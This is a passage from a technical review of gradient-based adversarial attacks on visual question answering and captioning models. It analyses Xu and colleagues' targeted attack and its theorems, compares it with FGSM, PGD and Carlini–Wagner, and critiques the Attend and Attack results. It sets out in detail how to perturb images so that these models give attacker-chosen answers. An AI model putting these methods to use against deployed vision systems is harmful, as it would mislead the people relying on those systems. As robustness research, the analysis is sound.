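Exactness also makes the weight easier to choose. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that the best penalty weight for attacks that look for the smallest change varies by orders of magnitude across images and models. The weight in those attacks affects the result at every distance, whereas λ₂ has no effect below distance 18 and only needs to be large enough beyond it, so a single value can work for thousands of attacks.

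### The algorithm

The algorithm in the supplemental material works as follows.

1. Add random noise to the source image, drawn uniformly between −20 and 20.
2. Run the model on the image and the target question to get the current answer.
3. If the current answer is the target and the iteration number is above 50, return the image and stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the gradient of ξ with respect to the pixels and update the image. Go back to step 2, for at most 1,000 iterations.
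5. If no iteration satisfies step 3, return the last image as a failure.

For the update, Xu and colleagues tried plain stochastic gradient descent, RMSProp and Adam, and Adam always gave the highest success rate. Carlini and Wagner had compared Adam with gradient descent, with and without momentum. All three methods found equally good images, but Adam found them much faster. Speed alone could therefore explain Adam's higher success rate under a limit of 1,000 iterations.

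Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, designed the method to keep two running averages for every value it adjusts, which here means every pixel value. One averages the recent gradients and the other averages their squares:

*m* ← 0.9*m* + 0.1*g*  and  *v* ← 0.999*v* + 0.001*g*²

The numbers are Kingma and Ba's recommended defaults, and *g* is the latest gradient. Both averages start at zero, so Adam first scales them up to correct for that start. It then moves the value by η · *m*/√*v* in the direction that lowers the objective, where η is the step size. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

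Multiplying every gradient by 1,000 would multiply *m* and √*v* by the same factor and leave the step unchanged. This helps because the gradient for a single pixel value is tiny and its scale depends on the model. At the first iteration, *m* and √*v* have the same magnitude after the correction, so every pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly η. Kingma and Ba show that later steps also stay approximately within η.

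Xu and colleagues set η to 1.0, so a pixel value moves by at most about one brightness level per iteration. Values whose gradient keeps the same sign move by nearly that much each time. If the sign keeps flipping, positive and negative gradients cancel in *m* but not in *v*, so the steps become small.

The random start uses much of the bound. If every pixel value gets its own random number between −20 and 20, the RMSE is 20/√3, or about 11.5. About 14 full-sized steps in a consistent direction unrelated to the noise would then bring the image to an RMSE of 18, where the penalty begins.

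This is hard to reconcile with the finished images' reported average distance of less than 10. The objective does not reduce a distance that is already below 18, and steps unrelated to the noise would increase it. The experiments may have started with a smaller change to the image than the printed method makes. For instance, adding one random number to the whole image would give an average starting distance of 10.

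#### When the attack stops

The check in step 3 can first succeed at iteration 51, after 50 updates. If the target becomes the top answer at iteration 12, the remaining updates before the check raise its probability further. If it first becomes the top answer at iteration 300, the algorithm stops immediately, possibly with the target barely ahead of the next answer. Easy targets should therefore end with higher adversarial probabilities than hard ones, partly because they get these extra updates.

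*Can you fool AI with adversarial examples on a visual Turing test?* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the same study, describes the attack as continuing until the adversarial probability reaches its maximum, but the printed algorithm doesn't do that. On the Gold set, almost every altered image ended with a probability above 0.7, which fits the printed rule if most of those targets became the model's top answer early in the attack.

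Gradient steps can get stuck in a local minimum, where no small change improves the image although a better one exists further away. Xu and colleagues therefore run the algorithm several times from different random starts and keep the best result, a technique they took from Carlini and Wagner. The supplemental material doesn't give the number of starts or define "best", though the natural choice would be the image with the highest probability for the target answer.

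The printed algorithm also has no step that keeps pixel values between 0 and 255 or rounds them to whole numbers, both of which an ordinary image file requires. Rounding changes the image only slightly, with an RMSE of about 0.3, but it could undo an attack that stopped with the target answer barely ahead. Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after rounding.

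### Two theorems about the objective

Xu and colleagues prove one result that explains the choice of τ and another that gives a condition under which the best image must satisfy the bound.

**Theorem 1.** If τ = ln *K*, the current-answer term is never negative.

When the current answer is the target, the term is zero. Otherwise it is λ₁(τ + ln *p*(*c*)), where *c* is the most probable of the *K* answers. Softmax makes the *K* probabilities add up to one, so the largest, *p*(*c*), is at least 1/*K*. Therefore ln *p*(*c*) is at least −ln *K*, and the term is at least zero.

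No constant τ smaller than ln *K* would work for every output. When the probabilities are almost equal, *p*(*c*) is close to 1/*K*, so the term is close to zero even with τ = ln *K*.

**Theorem 2.** Let *p*₀(*t*) be the target's probability on the source image. If λ₂ε > −ln *p*₀(*t*) + λ₁τ, then every image that minimises ξ lies within the bound.

Suppose a minimising image lay at a distance greater than *B*. Its distance penalty would then be greater than λ₂ε. The target term is never negative, because a probability can't exceed one, and the current-answer term is never negative, by Theorem 1. The whole objective would therefore be greater than λ₂ε.

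The source image, by contrast, has zero distance and zero penalty. Its target term is −ln *p*₀(*t*), and its current-answer term is at most λ₁τ, since the logarithm of a probability is never positive. The objective on the source image is therefore at most −ln *p*₀(*t*) + λ₁τ, which the theorem assumes is less than λ₂ε. The source image would then score lower than the supposed minimum, which is a contradiction.

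The proof depends on the safety margin ε. If ε were zero, the penalty would start at the bound itself and would be close to zero for an image just outside it. With the margin, the penalty is at least λ₂ε for every image outside the bound.

#### What the published settings guarantee

The published values give λ₂ε = 20 and λ₁τ = 8.0, so the theorem applies only if the cross-entropy of the target on the source image is below 12.0. The target's probability must therefore be above *e*⁻¹², or about 6 in a million. A target that starts with a probability of 0.001 easily meets this condition, with a cross-entropy of 6.9, but one that starts at one in a million has a cross-entropy of 13.8 and does not.

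An answer can easily have a probability below six in a million. If the model spread its probability evenly over its 3,000 answers, each would have 333 in a million, but once the top answer has more than about 98%, the other 2,999 average less than six in a million each. When the model confidently answers an easy question, the theorem could therefore fail to cover most possible targets.

A larger weight would fix this cheaply. With λ₂ = 20, the theorem would cover any target with an initial probability above roughly 10⁻¹⁴.

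The condition is also stricter than necessary, because the proof compares the outside image only with the source image. Suppose some image within distance 18 makes the model give the target answer. The target is then the most probable answer, so its probability is at least one in 3,000 and its cross-entropy is at most 8.0. The other two terms are zero, so the whole objective is also at most 8.0. An image outside the bound scores above 20, so it can't be the minimum, however improbable the target was at the start.

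The same comparison shows that the minimising image must also make the model give the target answer. The logit-gap identity implies that the objective is above 8.0 for any image that gets a different answer, leaving aside exact ties. So if some image within distance 18 of the source gets the target answer, the minimising image does too, and it lies at most 18.8 from the source, the distance at which the penalty alone reaches 8.0. Theorem 2 by itself does not establish whether the minimising image fools the model.

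Minimising the objective can miss successes at distances between 18 and 20. Suppose that the nearest image that gives the target answer is at distance 19.5, with a cross-entropy of 0.5 and a penalty of 15, for a total of 15.5. An image at distance 18 on which the target still trails by one logit has a total of only 9.0. The failed image therefore has the lower total, although the image at 19.5 satisfies both conditions of the definition. The margin thus takes away some of the distance the attacker is permitted, but this probably matters little when the average distance is below 10.

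### From the best image to the returned image

Theorem 2 is about the global minimiser, the image with the lowest objective value, but the algorithm returns whichever image it has reached when it stops. According to the supplemental material, with these settings the penalty ends up inactive, or at least its excess stays within ε, so the bound still holds. The theorem supports this for the minimiser, but it doesn't rule out that an image reached along the way violates the bound.

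The angle example shows how far the result of gradient descent can be from the global minimum. With a weight of 10 on the violation, the global minimum is exactly 30°. But gradient descent started at 85° moves up to 90° and stays there, because near 85° the cosine falls slightly faster than the penalty grows as the angle increases. At 90° the limit is violated and the total is 5, far above the 0.866 at 30°, but no small move reduces it. A larger weight narrows the range of bad starting points without removing it.

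Optimisation algorithms usually find only local minima, so they can get stuck outside the permitted region. Dolgopolik gives a condition that prevents this. The penalty must shrink at some minimum rate everywhere outside the region, and its weight must be large enough for that decrease to outpace any increase in the rest of the objective. He calls the condition rather restrictive.

Xu and colleagues' penalty meets the requirement on its slope. Wherever it is active, it falls by 10 for each unit moved straight towards the source image, whereas the sine in the example is almost flat near 90°. The other two terms can't strictly satisfy Dolgopolik's condition, because their sum jumps when the target wins. Away from the jump, a neural network's logits could still make these terms change by more than the penalty's 10 per unit of distance in places, and nobody has shown that MCB's or N2NMN's do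 not.

Once the target is the model's top answer, the attack gains little by increasing the distance further. With the target's probability at 0.30, the target term can fall by at most another 1.2, which would offset the penalty on only 0.12 units of distance in the penalised region. The risk of moving too far is greater before the target becomes the top answer, because the target term can then fall by more.

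Adam's momentum adds to that risk. As a simplified case, suppose an image has been moving straight outward at one unit per iteration and has just passed distance 18, where the penalty reverses every gradient without changing its strength. Because *m* still contains the earlier gradients, the image keeps moving outward for about five more iterations and covers roughly two more units, the whole safety margin. A stronger outward push could take it past 20.

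As printed, the algorithm never checks the distance before it returns an image, and the attack success rate depends only on the model's answer. An image at distance 20.5 that produced the target answer would count as a success. There are unlikely to be many such cases, because the average distance is below 10. Any that did occur would probably involve hard targets, where the attack ran for a long time against the distance penalty and stopped as soon as the model gave the target answer.

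An extra test that returns an image only if its distance is at most 20 would close the gap. Projection after every step would also enforce the bound, although Carlini and Wagner warn that clipping an image between steps can work poorly with optimisers that use momentum. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses a solver that, before it stops, measures how far the image violates the constraints and how close it is to a point where no small change would help.

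The second measurement matters when an attack fails. If the algorithm has not found a suitable image after 1,000 iterations, there may be none within the bound, or the search may have ended too early. Carlini and Wagner found in tests on image classifiers that 92% of the time, Adam came within 95% of the optimum in 1,000 iterations. They ran it for 10,000 iterations to be safe.

Liang and colleagues studied the same problem in two standard untargeted attacks, using 88 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset and 85 larger ones from ImageNet-100. They raised the iteration limits to 500 and 1,000 and recorded the iteration at which each attack found its best image. This varied greatly between images, and the default limits often stopped the search too soon. Even the raised limits may have been too low for some images. Restarts reduce the chance of a false failure, but a target that every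 run misses may still be reachable with a longer or better search.

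## Comparison with earlier gradient-based attacks

Researchers had developed several gradient-based attacks on image classifiers before Xu and colleagues turned to VQA. These attacks carry over easily because, once the question is fixed, a VQA model is a classifier with a few thousand classes. Xu and colleagues used one of them, the Carlini–Wagner attack, as a baseline for their new method. *Attend and Attack* (Sharma, Kalra and colleagues, 2018) compares a different new method with the Carlini–Wagner attack and three others.

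### A single signed step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, changes the image in one step. If *g* is the gradient of the target answer's cross-entropy with respect to the source image's pixels, the altered image is

*x*′ = *x* − ε∞ · sign(*g*)

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) presents the targeted attack as one step of gradient descent on the cross-entropy, with ε∞ as the limit on the change to any pixel value. An untargeted attack uses the gradient for the correct answer and adds the step instead of subtracting it, which makes that answer less probable.

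FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient because that limit applies to each value separately. If the cross-entropy were exactly linear, changing value *i* by δᵢ would change it by *g*ᵢδᵢ, so the attacker should change every value by the full ε∞ in whichever direction lowers the cross-entropy. For an image with just three values, gradients of 0.3, −0.001 and 0.02, and an ε∞ of 8, FGSM would change the values by −8, +8 and −8, lowering the linear estimate of the cross-entropy by 2.57. The middle value changes as much as the others, although it contributes almost nothing to the reduction.

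Xu and colleagues limit RMSE, and under that limit moving the middle value that far would be wasteful. The best linear step is then proportional to the gradient. For the same RMSE of 8, this step changes the three values by about −13.8, +0.05 and −0.9 and lowers the estimate by 4.17. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the Fast Gradient Value method, a variant of FGSM that uses the gradient itself.

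FGSM is exact for simple linear classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues used it on one that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, and raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% with pixel changes of a quarter of the full brightness range. FGSM's effect on deep networks is less predictable. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports an error rate of about 63–69% on ImageNet photographs for every ε∞ from 2 to 32 brightness levels. Larger steps made almost no difference, probably because the gradient at the source image is a poor guide so far away.

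Forcing a particular class is much harder for FGSM than causing an error. Carlini and Wagner tested three attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and looked for the smallest ε∞ at which each one worked. The table gives the success rates and, in brackets, the average size of the largest change to any pixel value, in brightness levels.

| Attack | Any wrong class | Random target class | Least likely class |
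|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% (1.0) | 2% (16) | 0% |
| Iterative version of FGSM | 100% (1.0) | 99% (2.6) | 98% (7.7) |
| Carlini–Wagner, L∞ version | 100% (1.0) | 100% (1.5) | 100% (2.6) |

The three attacks appear equally effective only when the attacker doesn't have to choose the class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and the VQA models have about 3,000 answers, so FGSM would probably be a poor way to force a particular answer. Neither VQA study tested FGSM for this purpose.

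### Repeated steps, momentum and projection

The iterative version recomputes the gradient after each small step. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, write its targeted form as

*x*ₖ₊₁ = clip(*x*ₖ − α · sign(*g*ₖ))

where *g*ₖ is the gradient at the current image and α is the step size. Clipping returns any value that has strayed too far to within ε∞ of its original, and keeps it between 0 and 255. They moved each value by one brightness level per step and took 10 steps for a limit of 8, or 20 for a limit of 16. Small steps also do less damage to the picture. At very high limits, FGSM made the images unrecognisable even to people, while the iterative method left their content intact.

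*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* adds a running total of past gradients, much as Adam does. The update in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), written for a target answer, is

*m*ₖ₊₁ = μ*m*ₖ + *g*ₖ/‖*g*ₖ‖₁  and  *x*ₖ₊₁ = *x*ₖ − α · sign(*m*ₖ₊₁)

Dividing by ‖*g*ₖ‖₁, the sum of the gradient's absolute values, gives each new gradient the same total weight. The decay rate μ sets how much of the past gradients carries over, and at μ = 0 the method is the ordinary iterative one. The step size is ε∞ divided by the number of steps, so the image can't leave the permitted range. Momentum is mainly meant to help the attack transfer to other models. An ordinary iterative attack can settle into a direction that works only on the model used to compute it, and averaging over past gradients keeps the direction steadier.

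Projected gradient descent (PGD) makes the return to the permitted range an explicit part of each step:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₖ − α · sign(*g*ₖ))

Here Π replaces the image with the nearest image within the bound. Under an L∞ limit, Π is the same clipping as before, so *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats the iterative method as essentially PGD. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) distinguishes the two because PGD has a random starting point and an unrestricted step size, which make the clipping necessary.

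Under an RMSE limit, projection shrinks the whole perturbation by one factor. For example, if the distance has reached 25 and *B* is 20, every change shrinks to 80% of its size. Neither VQA study included PGD with random starts, so its performance relative to their new attacks is unknown.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

FGSM and its descendants look for the most effective image within a limit. Carlini and Wagner look for the nearest image that works, by solving

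minimise ‖*x*′ − *x*‖² + *a* · *f*(*x*′)

where *a* is a weight and

*f*(*x*′) = max(*z*(*r*) − *z*(*t*), −κ)

The rival *r* is whichever answer other than the target *t* has the highest logit. While the rival leads, *f* is the size of its lead, so lowering *f* narrows the gap. Once the target leads by κ or more, *f* stays at −κ and its gradient is zero. A function with a flat part like this is called a hinge. The constant κ is the confidence margin, the lead at which the attack stops strengthening the target. Carlini and Wagner set it to zero by default.

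If the weight *a* is too small, leaving the image unchanged minimizes the objective, and if it is too large, the attack succeeds but distorts the image more than necessary. On handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with weights below 0.1, and always succeeded with weights above 1 but made larger changes. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for a suitable weight for each image. In their comparison of objective functions, they tried 20 weights per image.

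Pixel values must also stay in their valid range, here from 0 to 1. Instead of clipping them, the attack replaces each one with a new variable *w*:

*x*′ = ½(tanh(*w*) + 1)

Tanh only takes values between −1 and 1, so any *w* gives a valid pixel, and Adam can adjust *w* freely. The substitution slows changes near black and white, so a small change in *w* moves a brightness of 250 only about 8% as far as it moves a middle grey. Carlini and Wagner found images at an average distance of 3.41 when clipping after each step, against 3.47 with tanh, which suggests the substitution is more a convenience than an advantage.

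### Xu and colleagues' results

Both attacks succeeded on all 100 triples of the Gold set against both models. Xu and colleagues then ran both attacks on the 30,000 triples of VQA-A, with the following success rates for popular and rare targets combined:

| Source image | MCB, new attack | MCB, Carlini–Wagner | N2NMN, new attack | N2NMN, Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.67% | 94.10% | 94.25% | 93.82% |
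| 2 | 94.78% | 94.28% | 94.53% | 93.78% |
| 3 | 94.97% | 94.27% | 95.57% | 95.02% |
| 4 | 95.02% | 94.52% | 95.80% | 95.08% |
| 5 | 95.15% | 94.78% | 96.15% | 95.37% |

The new attack succeeded more often than Carlini–Wagner in all ten comparisons, but always by less than one percentage point. Over all five images, it failed 1,525 times on MCB, against 1,683 for Carlini–Wagner, and 1,422 times on N2NMN, against 1,616. It removed roughly a tenth of the failures, nearly all of them on rare targets. The ten comparisons are not fully independent, because every image was paired with the same targets and a hard target tends to be hard on all of them. On MCB, about three-quarters of the new attack's failures involved targets that failed on all five images, so a better attack may gain little.

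The two attacks differ far more in their adversarial probabilities. On the Gold set, the target had a probability above 0.7 for nearly all of the new attack's images. The cumulative curve for Carlini–Wagner is much higher on both Gold and VQA-A, meaning that many more of its images ended with low probabilities.

### Similar success, different confidence

Both findings follow from the objectives. Until the target becomes the top answer, both attacks reduce the gap between the logits of the current answer and the target. The only other influence on the Carlini–Wagner attack is a pull back towards the source image. The two attacks should therefore succeed about equally often.

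The two objectives differ once the target becomes more probable than its rival. Xu and colleagues' objective still favours a higher probability for the target. The Carlini–Wagner hinge becomes flat, so only the distance term has a gradient, and it pulls the image back towards the source until the rival leads again and the hinge pushes the image forward. The image that minimises the Carlini–Wagner objective therefore lies where the target and its rival tie, provided the hinge has enough weight to reach that point. Two tied answers can have a probability of at most 0.5 each, so the adversarial probability of the ideal result cannot exceed 0.5. In practice, an image may stop slightly past the tie.

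Xu and colleagues give a slightly different explanation, saying that the Carlini–Wagner attack stops once it fools the model, whereas theirs continues until the probability reaches its maximum. Their description of Carlini–Wagner also implies that it ends near the tie, since it stops at its first success. Their description of their own attack doesn't match their printed algorithm, which stops at the first success after iteration 50. If the target first becomes the model's top answer later than that, the new attack should end about as close to a tie as Carlini–Wagner does.

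A positive κ would have changed the comparison. A margin of κ logits makes the target *e*^κ times as probable as its nearest rival. If only one rival matters, a margin of 1 gives the target a probability of 73%, a margin of 2 gives 88%, and a margin of 5 gives 99.3%. Even in the worst case, with 2,999 equally strong rivals, a margin just above 8 would give the target more than half of the probability. Carlini and Wagner added κ to control confidence, and used values up to 40 in their transfer tests.

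### Was the comparison fair?

The description of the baseline contains no margin. According to the supplemental material from Xu and colleagues, it minimises

ReLU(*L*(*c*) − *L*(*t*)) + λ · *d*(*x*′, *x*)

with λ = 0.1 and the same tanh substitution, scaled to run from 0 to 255. *L*(*c*) and *L*(*t*) are the cross-entropies of the current answer and the target.

The paper's experiments can't have used this formula as printed. The difference *L*(*c*) − *L*(*t*) equals *z*(*t*) − *z*(*c*), the target's logit minus the current answer's. The current answer has the highest logit by definition, so the difference is never positive and the ReLU always returns zero. Only the distance term remains, and its minimum is the unaltered source image. If *c* instead meant the answer on the source image, the formula would be even worse, because it would penalise the attack for raising the target's logit above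 that answer's.

Swapping the two cross-entropies gives ReLU(*z*(*c*) − *z*(*t*)), which is the Carlini–Wagner hinge with κ = 0. An attack with the printed sign could not have reached success rates of 94%, so the mistake is almost certainly in the formula, not the experiment. The preprint has the same formula.

The zero margin (κ = 0) matters more. Xu and colleagues designed their objective to produce a high adversarial probability, but they left the Carlini–Wagner attack at a setting that favors the smallest change. The gap in probability therefore mostly reflects what each attack was set up to do. It doesn't show that Carlini–Wagner would have fallen short with a larger margin, such as κ = 5.

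Carlini–Wagner may do better on distortion. The reported average distance of less than 10 isn't broken down by method, but nothing in the new attack reduces a distance once it is below 18, whereas Carlini–Wagner reduces distance throughout. The new attack therefore probably changed the images more, perhaps a lot more, though separate figures would be needed to show by how much.

The baseline also used one weight λ, chosen by grid search, for every attack, whereas Carlini and Wagner adjust it for each image. At λ = 0.1, each unit of distance adds as much to the objective as a tenth of a logit. Suppose a target trails by 1.5 logits on the source image and the nearest successful image is at distance 18. The objective is then 1.5 for the source image and 1.8 for the successful one, so even a perfect optimiser would return an unsuccessful image. A smaller λ would let the attack reach that target.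 Such cases may be rare, but the success rates differ by only about half a percentage point, so a few of them could account for the difference.

The tanh substitution also restricted the baseline to valid pixel values. The new attack, as printed, has no such restriction. If the experiments followed the printed version exactly, the new attack could change very dark and very bright areas slightly more than the baseline could.

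### Attend and Attack

Sharma and colleagues ran untargeted attacks, so their results measure lost accuracy, not success at forcing a chosen answer. They attacked Show, Ask, Attend and Answer, a VQA model with an accuracy of 61.1% on their test questions. In one example, the question is what is in the top right corner of a picture, and the correct answer is "tree". The iterative sign method changed the model's answer to "coca-cola", the momentum version to "chips" and the new attack to "pole". FGSM and Carlini–Wagner left it as "tree".

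Their new attack trains a second network to produce perturbations, instead of optimising each image separately. The VQA model first computes its attention map and weights its image features accordingly, giving a grid of 14 by 14 positions. Four further layers enlarge the grid to a full perturbation of 448 by 448 pixels. During training, the VQA model's parameters stay fixed, and the second network learns to minimise

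‖*N*‖ − λ · *L*(correct answer)

where *N* is the perturbation and *L* is the cross-entropy on the altered image. Once trained, the network produces each perturbation in a single pass. In the published example, the noise falls mainly on the regions the VQA model was attending to, while the Carlini–Wagner noise covers the whole picture.

| Attack | Accuracy drop (points) | Relative drop | Stated noise | Ratio |
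|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 13.2 | 0.216 | about 0.68 | 0.315 |
| Iterative sign method | 20.3 | 0.332 | about 0.68 | 0.482 |
| Momentum sign method | 19.5 | 0.319 | about 0.68 | 0.469 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 12.1 | 0.199 | about 0.2 | 0.996 |
| Attend and Attack | 27.7 | 0.454 | 0.0048 | 94.58 |

The relative drop is the lost accuracy divided by the original 61.1%. Sharma and colleagues call it the attack success rate, but it doesn't measure the share of attempts that produce a target answer. Momentum did slightly worse than the plain iterative method, which is unsurprising when the attacker has full access to the model and the attack doesn't need to transfer to other models.

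#### The ratio of effect to noise

The last column gives the Attack Effectiveness to Noise Ratio, which Sharma and colleagues propose. It is the relative drop divided by the average squared change to a pixel value. They argue, reasonably, that most studies cap the noise at an arbitrary level and give no credit to attacks that stay well below it.

By this measure, the new attack scores 196 times as high as the iterative sign method. Its relative drop is only 1.4 times as large, so nearly all of the difference comes from its lower noise. Because the ratio divides by squared noise, making a perturbation ten times smaller multiplies the score by 100 if its effect stays the same. A nearly useless attack that lowered accuracy by a relative 1% with a squared noise of 0.0001 would score 100, higher than every attack in the table.

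The attacker also largely chooses the noise of a sign method by setting ε∞. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, FGSM caused about as many errors with steps of 2 brightness levels as with steps of 32. Using the smaller step would therefore multiply FGSM's ratio by roughly 256. A fair comparison would tune ε∞ for each method or plot lost accuracy against noise.

#### Noise in unknown units

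The stated noise levels are hard to interpret. The formulas for the baselines require pixel values between 0 and 1. On that scale, an average squared change of 0.68 is an RMSE of 0.82, or 210 brightness levels out of 255. No ordinary photograph can change that much, because a mid-grey pixel can move by only about 128 levels in either direction. If 0.68 is instead the average absolute change, it is still too large, at 173 levels.

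The new attack's noise figure of 0.0048 could mean very different amounts of change, depending on how it was measured. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the figure is a mean squared error, the RMSE is about 18 brightness levels, close to Xu and colleagues' bound of 20. If it is a plain average on the same scale, the change is 1.2 levels. If the values run from 0 to 255 and the figure is a mean squared error, the RMSE is 0.07 levels, and rounding to whole numbers would erase most of the perturbation. The noise may instead refer to pixel values that the model rescaled before processing, as many image networks do. The ratios between methods would stay the same under a uniform change of scale, but these figures don't show whether the altered images looked like the originals.

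#### Baselines that barely work

The baselines are surprisingly weak for attacks with full access to the model. FGSM left accuracy at 47.9%, close to the 50.39% that a different model, Agrawal and colleagues' early network, reached from the question alone. If the sign methods added as much noise as stated, FGSM may have done little more than obscure the image.

The Carlini–Wagner result is stranger. The same attack forced a chosen answer on all 100 of Xu and colleagues' Gold triples with both of their models, MCB and N2NMN. Here it only had to cause any error, which is easier, yet it reduced the accuracy of Show, Ask, Attend and Answer by only a fifth. That model would have to be far more robust than the other two to explain the difference, but its design is similar, with features from a residual network, an LSTM and an attention map.

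The implementation is a more likely cause. Sharma and colleagues' version replaces the hinge with the cross-entropy of the correct answer. To make the model wrong, the attack has to lower that answer's logit, but the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to that logit has a magnitude of one minus the answer's probability. At a probability of 0.99 the magnitude is only 0.01, while the hinge's gradient would still be at full strength. An attack with a fixed weight can then stall on the questions where the model is most confident, because the penalty for adding noise outweighs the resulting change in cross-entropy. Sharma and colleagues also don't mention searching for a suitable weight for each image.

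#### Results by question type

The accuracies for different types of question, in percent, give a more mixed picture than the overall drop.

| Attack | Yes/no | Number | Colour | Other | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8 | 31.7 | 62.3 | 41.2 | 61.1 |
| FGSM | 65.0 | 30.0 | 45.4 | 35.0 | 47.9 |
| Iterative sign method | 60.0 | 24.3 | 34.4 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| Momentum sign method | 60.7 | 25.0 | 35.5 | 27.1 | 41.6 |
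| Carlini–Wagner | 65.1 | 31.5 | 38.2 | 39.6 | 48.9 |
| Attend and Attack | 37.0 | 30.9 | 12.8 | 36.6 | 33.4 |

The new attack is by far the strongest on yes/no and colour questions. It hardly affects accuracy on number questions, and the iterative sign method lowers accuracy much more on both number and "other" questions. Sharma and colleagues conclude that colour questions are the easiest to attack and counting questions much harder. This is clearly true for their own method, but accuracy on number questions was also low before the attack, so it had less room to fall.

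The overall column is inconsistent with the rest of the table. If the four types cover the whole test, the overall drop must be an average of their drops, weighted by how common each type is. Under FGSM, the drop was 16.9 points on colour questions and at most 6.2 on any other type, so an overall drop of 13.2 is possible only if at least 65% of the questions were about colour. Attend and Attack caused a drop of 49.5 points on colour questions, so with that share its overall drop would be at least 32 points, but the table gives 27.7. Either the columns come from different sets of questions or some of the figures are wrong.

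### What the two comparisons support

The best-supported result is that an attacker with full access to the model can make MCB and N2NMN give plausible wrong answers, since two differently built attacks both succeeded every time. Attend and Attack shows that a trained network can cause many errors on a third VQA model without optimising each image separately, though it is unclear how visible its changes to the images are.

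Neither study shows that its new method is the best available attack. Xu and colleagues' method may have had a small lead in success because the Carlini–Wagner baseline used a fixed weight, and a large lead in probability because that baseline had no margin. Sharma and colleagues' method led against baselines that performed far below their usual level. A better test would give Carlini–Wagner a positive margin (κ) and a separate weight for each image, include PGD with several random starts, and compare all the attacks at the same measured distortion.

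## What resists the attack: attention, modular structure and the language prior

On the Gold set, neither MCB nor N2NMN resisted plausible wrong answers, the kind that matter most to an attacker. There was reason to expect more resistance, since attention might lead a model to ignore changes outside the relevant part of an image, and a modular network, assembled to fit the question, might be harder to mislead than a fixed one. Xu and colleagues also suggested that what a model has learned about language could protect it. In their results, only this language prior often stopped the attack, mainly when the target made little sense as an answer.

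### Forcing captions without moving the boxes

Object detectors draw boxes around the things in an image and then label each box. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued that having to locate objects probably makes detectors hard to attack. They ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on images of stop signs that other researchers had covered with posters or stickers to fool a classifier. Both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

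The classifier received a tight crop of each sign, but a detector has to find its own box and rarely places it exactly. The adversarial pattern therefore reaches the labelling stage shifted and rescaled, which may be enough to stop it from working. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

Xu and colleagues tested localisation with a different kind of model, the network described in *DenseCap* (2015), which picks out regions of an image and writes a caption for each, with a confidence score. They changed the pixels so that the captions changed to a chosen sentence while the region proposals stayed in place.

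The attack succeeded on 99.65% of the image-caption pairs in the Caption A test set and 97.24% in Caption B. These figures use a lenient measure based on METEOR, which scores how much two sentences overlap and gives some credit for synonyms. The cut-off was 0.15, which is within the range of 0 to 0.25 that *DenseCap* uses in its own evaluation, but a caption can reach it with only part of the target's wording. Exact matches were much rarer, though they still made up over 30% of the top-ranked captions, so the attacker could steer captions towards a chosen meaning much more reliably than towards exact wording.

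The supplemental material reports 17 failures on Caption A and 148 on Caption B. (If each set had about 5,000 pairs, as the Caption A figures indicate, 148 failures would give a success rate of 97.04%, so one of the Caption B figures is probably slightly off.) All 17 Caption A failures had the target "white clouds in blue sky". The VQA failures were also concentrated on particular targets.

The DenseCap result doesn't contradict Lu and colleagues. An imprecise box protects a detector from a painted sign because the attacker can't predict the camera's angle and distance, or where the box will fall. The box on a digital image may be just as imprecise, but it is the same every time the model processes the file, and the gradient already accounts for its position. Physical attacks on detectors followed, including those in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017). The altered stop signs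 in *ShapeShifter* (2018) fooled Faster R-CNN, but the changes were large enough that a person would probably notice them.

### Where the models attend

Both VQA models weight the regions of an image before answering. Changes outside the right object would have little effect if the weights stayed on that object, but the models compute the weights from the same pixels that the attacker controls.

Xu and colleagues published attention maps for three images from the Gold set, before and after the attack. For one image, the question is about a traffic sign. Both models attend to the stop sign in the original photograph, but in the altered versions they attend to a nearby street sign and give a one-way sign as the answer. Xu and colleagues suggest that the street sign helps the attack because, like a one-way sign, it is a long rectangular metal plate. They conclude that the attack fools both the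 attention step and the classification step.

The maps alone can't separate those two effects. Let *v*ᵢ be the features of region *i* and *a*ᵢ its weight, with a prime marking the values after the attack. The change in the weighted sum that the model uses for its answer is

Σ *a*′ᵢ*v*′ᵢ − Σ *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢ = Σ (*a*′ᵢ − *a*ᵢ)*v*ᵢ + Σ *a*′ᵢ(*v*′ᵢ − *v*ᵢ)

The first sum on the right is the effect of moving the attention, and the second is the effect of altering the features. An attention map shows only the change in the weights, so the attack could still have succeeded mostly by making the stop sign's features resemble those of a one-way sign, with the shift in attention as a side effect. Running the model on the altered features with the original attention map would help show which effect mattered more.

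Three chosen images are also a small sample, and there is no control. Attention might shift after any change of similar size, or after failed attacks as well as successful ones. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) includes one such control for OpenVLA, a robot-control model. A patch of random noise left the model's attention largely stable, while an adversarial patch drew a disproportionate share of it away from the important objects. This supports the idea that adversarial changes affect attention in a way that noise does not, but the comparison covers only three words of the instruction and uses a visible patch, not a faint change to the whole image.

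*VIP* (2025) also shows attention moving away from the part of an image the attack was meant to hide. But its attention maps come from the layers the attack targeted, so they mainly confirm that the optimisation worked.

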